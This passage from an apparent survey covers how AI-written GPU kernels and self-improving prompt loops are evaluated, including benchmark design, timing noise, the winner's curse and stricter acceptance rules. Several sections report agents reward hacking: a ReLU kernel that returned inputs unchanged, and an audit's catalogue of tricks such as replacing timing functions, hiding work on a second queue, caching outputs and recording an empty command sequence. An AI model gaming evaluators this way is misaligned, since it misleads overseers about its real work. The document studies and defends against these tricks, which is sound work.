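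They also made the correctness test stricter. The original inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1. The new test adds hidden versions in which every number is multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. This caught a kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a measured speedup of 374×, for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If an input was the same size as the test input, the kernel returned it unchanged, which is correct if no number is negative.

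With both the hidden inputs and the faster reference, GPT-5.5's mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. It was still the best of the seven models, so none of them beat PyTorch on average. The faster reference lowered the speedup more than the hidden inputs did. On tasks that chain several operations, the faster reference alone lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, where shortcuts are easiest, the hidden inputs lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference then lowered it to 0.90.

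This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can't write fast kernels, since its speedup on the chained tasks was 1.63 in a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default. Even the stricter reference is lenient in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues didn't turn on PyTorch's compiler, which merges operations automatically.

The models also saw no errors or run times that they could use to improve their kernels. Each made five independent attempts at a task, and the fastest correct one counted. The 0.88 figure therefore describes single-turn generation, and an agent that times and revises its kernels could do much better.

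### Distance from the hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench, the Nvidia benchmark on which CompoundingKernel competed, adds a target that doesn't depend on anyone's software. For each task, Lin and colleagues calculate

T_limit = max( operations / peak computing rate , bytes moved / memory bandwidth )

The chip can compute and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the shortest possible runtime. For example, one task multiplies matrices and adds another array to the result. It has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds on a B200 GPU at 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the shortest possible runtime for the task.

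The earlier example about dividing credit used the same score, S = (T_base − T_limit) / ((T − T_limit) + (T_base − T_limit)), where T is the kernel's running time and T_base is the baseline's. With T_limit at 50 microseconds and T_base at 100, the scores are as follows.

| Running time (microseconds) | Speedup over the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
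| 60 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Reducing the time from 100 to 75 microseconds adds 0.17 to the score, and reducing it from 75 to 50 adds 0.33, so the same saving adds more as the time gets shorter. The benchmark's overall score is the arithmetic mean of its task scores.

Speedup over PyTorch doesn't measure how close a kernel is to the chip's limit. A kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take ten times the minimum time possible on the chip. Across Lin and colleagues' tasks, speedup had almost no correlation (0.10) with distance from the limit.

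Their other argument for the score is weaker. They report a correlation of 0.98 between the score S and h, the fraction of the gap between reference and limit that a kernel closes. But if the reference is also the baseline, as it was in this comparison, the definitions imply S = 1/(2 − h), so the correlation would be high for any set of kernels.

The score is also less fixed than the limit, because Nvidia may replace the baseline programs, which it keeps private, with faster ones. In the example, a kernel that takes 60 microseconds scores 0.83, but it would score 0.67 if the baseline's time fell from 100 to 70 microseconds. The agents that Nvidia used to build the baselines had a median score of 0.73 with PyTorch as the midpoint. Their kernels then became the new midpoint, so they would score 0.50 on the public leaderboard. CompoundingKernel's leading scores on that leaderboard can therefore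 be compared only with scores measured against the same version of the baselines.

The limit can also be too low, for instance because the chip has to slow down to stay within its power budget. Or it can be too high, because the calculation uses only the input sizes, and a kernel may be able to skip work if the input values follow a pattern.

### What Nvidia's audit rejected

While building the baselines, Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of their agents' submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking. The kinds of reward hacking differ in what the evaluator ended up measuring.

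| Class | Rejected | What the evaluator measured by mistake | New check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced precision | 259 (6.4%) | Cheaper arithmetic than the task called for | Tighter tolerances |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 (3.3%) | A time that the submission itself supplied | Confirm that the timing functions are still the originals |
| Work on a second queue | 100 (2.5%) | Only the part of the work on the queue with the timer | Forbid extra queues and wait for all work to finish |
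| Stored outputs | 67 (1.6%) | Copying an earlier result | Copy the inputs to a new memory address before each run |
| Other | 29 (0.7%) | Mostly work hidden in other threads or skipped after the first correct run | Count threads and repeat the correctness test with new inputs |

One submission recorded its work as a replayable sequence of GPU commands. The kernel ran during the recording and wrote the correct answer to memory, but the recording was empty. Each timed replay therefore finished very quickly without doing any work, and the correct answer was still in memory from the earlier run.

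The largest class, lowering numerical precision, is also the most debatable. Lin and colleagues allow it where a task doesn't need full precision and the output meets a tight tolerance. Zhang and colleagues go further and build lower precision into their reference. So whether lowering precision counts as cheating depends on what the task specifies. If a benchmark relies on the tolerance alone to settle this, agents will submit kernels that lower precision as far as the tolerance allows.

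Like the similar rule in CANN Bench, the ban on extra queues restricts honest work, and it doesn't apply to Nvidia's own baselines. A language model also reads the submitted code for tricks that the automatic checks miss, and a person reviews any kernel before it becomes a baseline. The 14.5% counts only what these checks detected in one set of agents, so it isn't a general rate of cheating.

A kernel's measured speedup can depend heavily on whether each timed run uses new inputs. Budanaz and colleagues tested a solution by the Qwen3.8-27B model that stored its result. It reached a speedup of 5,309 on fixed inputs, but only 20 when each run used new ones.

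### Timing noise

Even without cheating, a kernel's measured time can be inaccurate. Shui and colleagues timed one kernel twice on 126 test cases, and the two averages differed by 0.7%. On one group of 18 cases, they differed by 2.9%. Late in a search, many real improvements are no larger than these differences. For example, the team's final change to an attention kernel cut its average time by 0.8%, from 11.27 to 11.18 microseconds.

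The simplest remedy is to time the candidate and the incumbent side by side. Suppose the incumbent took 4.00 milliseconds in round 1. By round 50 the chip is warmer and runs everything 3% slower. A candidate that is 2% faster than the incumbent now takes 4.04 milliseconds, so a loop that compares it with the old 4.00 discards it. If the loop times the incumbent again, it gets 4.12 milliseconds and keeps the candidate. Alternating between the two programs also cancels most of the drift during the measurement.

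Shui and colleagues compare each candidate with a baseline from the same round, first on two or three representative cases. A candidate that passes then runs on all the cases, and it replaces the incumbent only if the whole set improves and no output becomes wrong. The full run is necessary because a change can speed up a kernel on one input size and slow it down on others. The team rejected one kernel variant that was correct but raised the average time to 0.496 milliseconds, compared with 0.286 for the version they kept.

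Winning solutions also need to be timed again. The new timings must replace the original score, since averaging the two would keep part of any luck in the first. Shui and colleagues repeat the measurement for promising kernels, and the 0.8% gain was measured in such repeats. The gain is also easier to believe because the change removed calculations on empty data.

A third remedy is to accept a candidate only if it is faster than the incumbent by some minimum gain. Suppose each measured time has a random error of 1%, so that the ratio of two times has an error of about 1.4%. A plain keep-if-better rule then accepts half of the candidates that are exactly as fast as the incumbent. Requiring a gain of 3% reduces this to about 2%, but it also rejects more than nine in ten candidates that are really 1% faster. Nine independent timings of each program reduce the error of the ratio to about 0.5%,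 so a minimum gain of 1% then also accepts only about 2% of equally fast candidates, but the extra timings take more GPU time.

Budanaz and colleagues use a statistical test instead of a fixed minimum. The test compares every timing of the candidate with every timing of the reference and counts how often the candidate was faster. They credit a speedup only if chance would produce a count that lopsided less than 10% of the time, and otherwise record the speedup as 1. They treat slowdowns the same way. The 10% level is reasonable for grading a finished kernel, since a false speedup will usually be tiny. But a loop that used this level to decide which candidates to keep would accept about ten of every hundred that were no faster than the current solution.

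Budanaz and colleagues cite a study that re-evaluated four benchmarks by timing 30 runs of each program labelled as fast. Only 6% of these programs were significantly faster than the ordinary versions.

### The kernel inside a working system

A kernel is normally a small part of a larger program. If it takes 10% of the program's running time and becomes five times as fast, the program's running time falls to 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92 of the original, an overall speedup of only 1.09 times. The kernel also has to work with the program's other code, which an isolated test doesn't check.

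*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 31 tasks built from real changes to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models for many users. An agent writes a kernel in Triton, a programming language for GPUs, and the test harness substitutes it for the original. The kernel then has to pass its unit tests, preserve the language model's accuracy, and be at least 98% as fast as the human developers' version in both the time until the first word of an answer and the time per word after that. The 2% margin allows for timing noise, which averaged about 1% in the paper's tests.

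Across five model configurations, the agents passed all unit tests on an average of 43% of tasks but met all the conditions on only 19%. More than half of the kernels that passed the unit tests therefore failed in the complete system. The best model, Qwen3.5, succeeded on 8 of 31 tasks and the worst on 4, so the benchmark is too small to rank the models reliably. The models date from early 2026 or before.

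*FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from testing kernels alone with scores from running them inside complete AI models. Five agents optimised the kernels of 11 models, often for hours per kernel, and the results were measured against the expert-written kernels in current production software. Tested alone, the kernels from four of the five agents were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the experts'. Inside the complete models, no agent's average speedup was above 1.25.

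When Oliaro and colleagues installed 110 sets of kernels without changes, only 22 ran correctly. The main causes of failure were conflicts with PyTorch's compiler and crashes on input sizes that the kernel tests had not included. To get any speedup, they replaced the kernels that broke a model with the originals.

The agents' kernels also interfered with each other. Of 71 large components that were correct and no slower than the original when run on their own, 26 gave wrong results once the smaller kernels inside them came from the same agent. When the agents instead built the large components on top of their own finished small kernels, the number that were correct and no slower than the original rose from 45 to 80. This supports letting agents build on their earlier work and testing the pieces together.

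Scoring kernels in isolation even ranked the agents in the wrong order. On large components, kernels written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a mean speedup of 4.74, compared with 3.05 for KDA, which runs the same Claude model in a harness that adds planning and review. In the complete models, KDA scored 1.11 and Claude Code scored 0.35. Their speedups there were similar (1.13 for KDA and 1.09 for Claude Code), but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in 6.

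That threefold difference depends on the scoring rule, which multiplies speedup by correctness and by the share of models that work. An agent that changed nothing would score about 1.00 and beat every entry except KDA's two. That ranking is sensible for someone who has to install the kernels unattended, but someone who can test each model and keep the old kernels where necessary would care more about the speedups, which barely differ.

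A test of the whole system is also a poor guide during the search. If a kernel takes 2% of the running time, reducing its time to zero would improve the total by only 2%, which is hard to tell from noise. Oliaro and colleagues therefore give agents the isolated score as quick feedback and use the complete models for the final ranking.

### Separating model, harness and chip

The comparison between KDA and Claude Code suggests that a harness can matter a great deal, but a single comparison may also reflect luck. HPCAgent-Bench, from a group at ETH Zurich, has 722 kernels and a procedure for such questions. An experiment fixes the model, the programming language, the chip, the harness and the tools. Budanaz and colleagues then change exactly one of these and run the same kernels again. The effect on speed is

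speed ratio = geometric mean of the speedups after the change / geometric mean before it

calculated over the kernels solved both times. They calculate similar ratios for the success rate and for the cost in tokens. The result is "different" if a statistical test finds an effect, "equivalent" if the data rule out a change in speed of more than a factor of 1.2, and otherwise inconclusive.

Of 48 comparisons, 6 showed a difference in speed, 5 showed equivalence, and 37 were inconclusive. On a set of 20 kernels, for instance, the other harnesses' kernels were 1.14 times as fast as Claude Code's, but the uncertainty ranges from 0.94 to 1.38. Removing the agents' access to scores had a clearer effect, making their kernels about 12% slower.

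Many comparisons were inconclusive because the agents' results vary far more from run to run than the timings do. Budanaz and colleagues ran two models 20 times each on four kernels with the same setup. On one text-search kernel, Qwen3.8-27B chose four different algorithms, and its speedups ranged from 0.51 to 100. With one run per kernel on 40 kernels, the smallest difference the benchmark can reliably detect is about 1.3 to 2 times. Detecting smaller differences would take more runs rather than better timing.

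The chip's effect is easier to isolate because the finished kernels can run on a second machine without the agent. Budanaz and colleagues took kernels written for AMD's MI300A and tested them on Nvidia's GH200. Both machines have a CPU and a GPU.

| Language | Left out because written for one chip | Correct among the rest | Rank correlation of speedups | Mean speedup, relative to the first machine |
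|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (CPU) | 29% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Fortran (CPU) | 0% | 93% | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| HIP (GPU) | 25% | 95% | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Triton (GPU) | 4% | 98% | 0.95 | 1.09 |

About 70% of the C and HIP kernels worked on the second machine, counting those that Budanaz and colleagues left out because they could not test them. Their description of the kernels as portable applies only to the ones they could test.

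The size of a speedup also depends on the hardware. The C kernels' mean speedup was 1.61 times as high on the GH200, mainly because they made better use of its 72 processor cores than the reference did. So part of the change comes from how the reference runs on the GH200, though its code didn't change.

The high rank correlations mean that kernels with a large speedup on one machine tended to have a large one on the other. This may largely reflect which references were slow to begin with. The correlations don't show that the faster of two candidates for the same task would also be faster on the other chip, and a loop that keeps only improvements relies on this. If a loop selects kernels on one chip for use on another, it should time its best few candidates again on the second chip.

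The hardware limit also changes, and not always in proportion. In the matrix task above, arithmetic set the limit at 0.06 milliseconds, and moving the data took 0.016. On a chip with five times the computing rate and the same memory bandwidth, the arithmetic would take 0.012 milliseconds, so memory would set the limit. Speeding up the arithmetic, which was the agent's right priority on the first chip, would then matter less than moving fewer bytes.

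## Why does the best score of a long run overstate the gain?

A measured gain is the true gain plus an error. If someone picks one candidate in advance and measures it, the error is as likely to be negative as positive, so the measured gain is right on average. A keep-if-better loop measures many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A candidate can score highest because it is better or because its error was large and positive, so the winner's error is positive on average, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

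Suppose four kernels are equally fast, and timing noise gives each measurement an error of about 1%. The kernel with the fastest measurement will appear about 1% faster than the average of the four, and the loop will record this as progress.

### The size of the effect

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the effect. Suppose a round produces K candidates. Their true gains have a standard deviation of s, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of e. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner's advantage over the average candidate is, on average,

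measured advantage = κ × √(s² + e²)

true advantage = measured advantage × s² / (s² + e²)

where κ is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The fraction in the second line is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences between the candidates.

For example, if the true gains of four candidates have a spread of 1 point and are measured with an error of 2 points, the measured gains have a spread of √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24 points. The winner then looks 1.03 × 2.24 ≈ 2.3 points better than the average candidate. Since a fifth of the variance comes from true differences, 0.46 points of that lead are real and the other 1.84 are luck.

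| Candidates | Measurement error | Winner looks better by | Winner is better by | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 points | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| 16 | 2 points | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 1 point | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.5 points | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.23 |

Testing more candidates produces a better winner, but the winner's score also overstates its quality by more. Reducing the measurement error in each score improves both the choice of winner and the accuracy of its score, but halving that error takes four times as many test items.

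The loop compares the winner with the incumbent, and the average candidate may be worse than the incumbent. If the average candidate is 1 point worse, the winner in the first row scores 1.3 points higher than the incumbent but is really 0.54 points worse, so the loop accepts a harmful change and records it as a gain.

Accepting a candidate only when it outscores the current solution adds to the bias, even with one candidate per round. A candidate that is really 2 points worse, measured with a standard error of 2 points, has a 16% chance of outscoring the current solution. When it does, it scores about 1 point higher on average.

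### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested this on language models that improve their own instructions. A model starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it gets the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction. The selection set stays the same in every round. The held-out score comes from 600 other items.

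Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting the main study, which had 336 runs. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Each result below is an average over eight runs, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
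|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

With 16 items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the run, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

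A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not clearly on the other two tasks. It made little difference where there was hardly any real gain to find.

In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round candidates were better than the original. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of candidates were better than the instruction they would replace, and the average candidate was 0.2 to 13.5 points worse, depending on the model and task. Larger or newer models wrote harmful rewrites about as often as smaller or older ones. After the first round, a loop therefore mostly has to reject bad changes, and it can't do so reliably with 16 items, because one extra correct answer raises the score by 6.25 points.

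The formula predicted the average effect well but not the effect in each setting. For changes accepted in the first round, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, close to the 9.0 predicted by the model behind the formula. But on TREC with the smaller model, the prediction was 5.9 points and the actual excess was 1.9, while on Banking77 the prediction was 7.0 and the actual excess was 12.9. Each of these figures rests on only four to six accepted changes. The prediction also requires an estimate of the candidates' true quality, which Hu and Tang took from earlier runs.

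A long run spends most of its time improving a solution that is already good, so a test that starts from a good instruction is more relevant. Hu and Tang gave the newer Qwen3.5-4B an instruction from one of its own earlier runs. With 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. They added half of these runs after the first half gave unclear results, so the significance tests are weaker evidence, but the results of both halves go in the same direction.

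### Prompt optimisers

The best score also overstates the gain in widely used tools. GEPA improves a prompt by having a model reflect on its failures, and it keeps a pool of promising versions. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Both return the version that scores best on a validation set, which serves as the selection set. Hu and Tang ran each tool five times per setting.

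| Tool and starting point | Task | Gain reported / real, 16 items | Gain reported / real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, its own best program | TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
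| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

A longer search made GEPA's reported gain less accurate. On TREC with 16 items, raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,250 scored answers increased the reported gain to 45.0 points, while the real gain was 18.5. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures don't discredit them.

The larger validation set made GEPA's reports much more accurate, but it didn't lead to clearly better programs. Both versions had the same budget, so GEPA could try far more candidates with 16 items than with 256. After 2,250 scored answers, its pool held 91 programs with the smaller set and 9 with the larger one. For MIPROv2, which chose from practically the same instructions in both cases, the larger set doubled the real gain on TREC. A small selection set can therefore be reasonable for someone who wants a good prompt and will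 test it separately afterwards, but its scores don't measure progress.

### Reusing the same items

The formula assumes that each round uses new test items, but most loops reuse the same ones. The current best solution then keeps its lucky score, and each later candidate has to beat that score.

Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 70%, but it scores 76% on the selection set by luck. If a candidate with a true accuracy of 73% scores 73%, the loop rejects it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. On new items, the incumbent would score 70% on average, and the better candidate would usually win.

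Lock-in slows the growth of the overstatement. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 7.6 points over the first three rounds, 11.8 over rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 over rounds 11 to 20. Changes accepted against an already selected incumbent each added 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 that the formula for new items would give. This fits lock-in but doesn't prove it, because later candidates may share some of the incumbent's luck.

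Lock-in could also make the loop miss real improvements, though these may be rare. Late in the runs, only 2.3% of candidates improved held-out accuracy by more than 1.8 points, about the precision of the 600-item test.

Drawing new items each round may not solve the problem. Hu and Tang tried it in a small experiment, with 64 items and three runs per version. The loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and its held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The experiment is too small to be conclusive, but the result makes sense if most candidates are harmful. With new items, harmful candidates get another chance to win by luck every round, and they no longer have to beat the incumbent's earlier lucky score. If every available change were slightly harmful, the solution would get steadily worse while the loop recorded a gain at each step.

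### The theory of repeated testing

Statisticians studied the reuse of test items before language-model agents existed. Testing many solutions on one set is fairly harmless if all of them were fixed beforehand. For k solutions and n items, the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 4,000 items, there is a 95% chance that one solution's score is within 2.1 percentage points of its true accuracy. With 1,000 solutions, the margin has to widen to 3.6 points for there to be a 95% chance that every score falls within it.

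This guarantee fails once the choice of a solution depends on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning contests to show how badly it can fail. Suppose the hidden answers are all yes or no. The attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 lists and 4,000 items, the vote scores about 61% on those items but still scores 50% on any others.

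Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, found a way to keep scores reliable even when each question depends on earlier answers. Their method limits how much each answer reveals about the particular items in the test set. In principle, the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of items. Thresholdout, a practical version from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), compares a solution's score on the training data with its score on the test set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. Otherwise it returns the test score with random noise added.

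Blum and Hardt explain that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can use n items to give accurate answers to many more than n² questions that depend on earlier answers. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) reduced the number of items that such methods need, but this limit still applies.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoid this barrier by requiring a leaderboard to be accurate only about the best score so far. Their mechanism, the Ladder, therefore reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

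```
best = infinity
for each submission:
    error = the submission's error rate on the test items
    if error < best - margin:
        best = error, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin
    show best
```

Suppose the margin is 1 point and the leaderboard shows an error rate of 20%. If a submission has an error rate of 19.5%, the leaderboard still shows 20%, so the participant can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse. If a submission has an error rate of 18.8%, the leaderboard changes to 19%, and the next submission has to get below 18% to change it again.

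The rule works because it reveals so little. An error rate can fall by a full point at most 100 times, so even a million submissions produce only about 100 new scores. This limits the number of different paths that a participant's choices can take, and Blum and Hardt apply the ordinary guarantee to all of these paths at once. With a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error is at most in the order of

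(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the guaranteed bound is about 16 points before multiplying by a constant factor, so it is too loose to be useful for selection sets of 16 or even 256 items.

The Ladder does much better in practice than the guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt's experiments used a version that sets its own margin, based on how much the old and new solutions differ from item to item. Under the voting attack, an ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the ranking barely changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

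The mechanism also depends on identifying each participant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a participant with M accounts increases the number of items needed about M-fold. Ten agents that share notes but each have their own Ladder would pose the same problem.

The Ladder's main drawback for an agent loop is that it hides test-by-test results and error messages. An evaluator could still give the agent detailed feedback by taking it from other items. In their main study, Hu and Tang took the examples of mistakes from a separate set, but the inflation with 16 items was still 13 to 20 points. Choosing the highest score creates a bias even if the agent learns nothing about the test items, so hiding them from the agent is not enough.

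### Stricter acceptance rules

If the loop accepts too many lucky candidates, one remedy is to require more evidence. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test based on betting. The test runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same items and counts only those that exactly one of them gets right. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the candidate for each counted item. The stake grows by half if the candidate is right and shrinks by half if the incumbent is. The loop accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20.

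If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the evaluator checks the stake, so the evaluator can stop the test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With no losses, the stake passes 20 on the eighth win (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6).

Shawn tried this on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, using 40 items to select changes and leaving 120 unused. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real improvement. The keep-if-better rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the unused items. PACE accepted only the real improvement and needed about 18% fewer evaluations. In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find and the models' answers were partly random.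 The keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them useless, while PACE accepted fewer than one.

This shows that PACE rejects useless changes, but a simpler paired test with a fixed number of items did almost as well. In the first experiment, PACE's final accuracy was no better than the keep-if-better rule's for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its lead for the 3-billion-parameter model was within the noise. When Shawn made the real improvement smaller, PACE gained 14 points and the keep-if-better rule gained 18.

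The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time, so PACE could still accept about five of 100 useless candidates. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee doesn't hold if the loop first picks the best of several candidates or reuses its items.

Hu and Tang compared three other rules with the keep-if-better rule over whole runs. McNemar's test accepts a candidate if chance would rarely produce so large a lead over the incumbent on the items where their results differ. Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. A Bayesian rule uses earlier runs to estimate how good candidates usually are, and accepts the best one only if its expected true gain is positive. The table gives the held-out gains with 16 selection items.

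| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Bayesian rule | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 5.0 |
| McNemar's test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

None of the stricter rules beat the keep-if-better rule on average, though the differences for select-then-confirm and the Bayesian rule could be due to chance. McNemar's test was too strict for so few items. It accepted only three changes in 32 runs, compared with 69 for the keep-if-better rule, and so missed most of the large early gains on TREC.

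The same rules looked better when Hu and Tang tested them on single decisions with new items, where the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better per decision than the keep-if-better rule. They probably looked worse in whole runs because the incumbent's lucky score already makes it harder to replace. A stricter rule makes replacing it harder still, and can also reject a first rewrite that would have helped a lot.

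*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar result from testing changes to an agent's harness on data-science coding problems. Many candidate changes reached a preset improvement target on 56 unused tasks, but only two passed the separate validation test on 48 tasks. Both also reached the target, so the validation test was reliable when it accepted a change, but it seems to have missed many good ones.

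Strict rules make sense when each change is risky or takes a lot of work, such as when someone has to review and install it. They are a poor way to correct an overstated score, because the reported scores are still those of the candidates that passed. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule's final inflation was still between 10 and 22 points.

### Measuring the gain on unused items

The gain can be reported accurately without changing the search. Hu and Tang's simplest remedy is to score the starting and final versions on items that the loop never used. In runs with 16 selection items, they compared several estimates of the gain with the gain on 300 other held-out items.

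| Estimate of the gain | Average bias | Typical error of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Selection scores | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Selection scores, reduced by the formula | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Scoring both versions on 64 unused items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search used. This removes the average bias, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average true gain in these runs (6.2 points). A run that gained 6 points could easily appear to have gained nothing or 12 points. Measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred items.

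The formula also removes most of the average bias without using extra resources, but it doesn't help much with single runs. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on the other two tasks.

The unused items must also stay out of every later decision. If someone runs the loop five times and publishes the run that scores best on the 64 items, they have used those items for selection.

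*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method that also does not change the search. PACE decides which changes to accept during the search, while SIREN estimates how good the result is after the search ends. It freezes the list of final candidates and splits a separate set of items in half ten times. For each split, it scores the candidates on one half, gives higher-scoring ones more weight, and calculates their weighted average score on the other half. The estimate is the average over all ten splits, and a resampling method provides the error bars.

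Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions with 11 open models and two search methods. When they scored all candidates on the separate items and reported the best score, it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's results were within 0.2 points of that value.

This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting, which treats all candidates nearly equally. A candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight. SIREN's result is therefore close to the average quality of the shortlist, whereas most users would install the best candidate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps partly reflect this difference in targets.

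Another method in their comparison picks the best candidate on one half of the items and measures it on the other half. This gives a better estimate of the winner's curse alone, because no item is used for both selection and measurement. The simple best score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this method's result in all four combinations of subject and search method. This method's result is also closer to the figure needed by a user who will install the best candidate.

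Testing on unused items can't correct for a fault in the evaluator. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which audits published gains from GEPA and a similar method, found that one spreadsheet benchmark's evaluation code read formulas without calculating them, so every formula counted as an empty cell. An instruction to write plain numbers instead of formulas would raise the score on both used and unused items.

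It is hard to say how many published results have a proper held-out test. Hu and Tang cite Arce's (2026) audit of 41 papers, which found that studies of self-improving agents commonly omit such controls. Another audit, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), found that 54 of 90 papers (60%) had an evaluation fully independent of selection, as did 9 of 20 (45%) in a smaller group. These figures are rough, because the coders agreed on this point for only 67% of the papers they compared. Many papers apparently describe their test sets too vaguely for readers to tell whether the loop had already used them.

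## When do solutions fit the test and not the task?

A score inflated by lucky measurement errors usually falls when someone measures the same cases again. But a score can also be accurate for the tested cases and a poor guide to others. For example, a kernel may be fast only on the matrix sizes used in the loop. Timing it more carefully on those sizes would confirm its score, so someone has to run it on other sizes to find the problem.

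*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) calls the difference between an evaluator's score and a solution's true quality the proxy-quality gap. This gap can appear when a loop tests too few kinds of cases, or tests each candidate for much less time than the real task takes.

### Twenty-two kernel tasks

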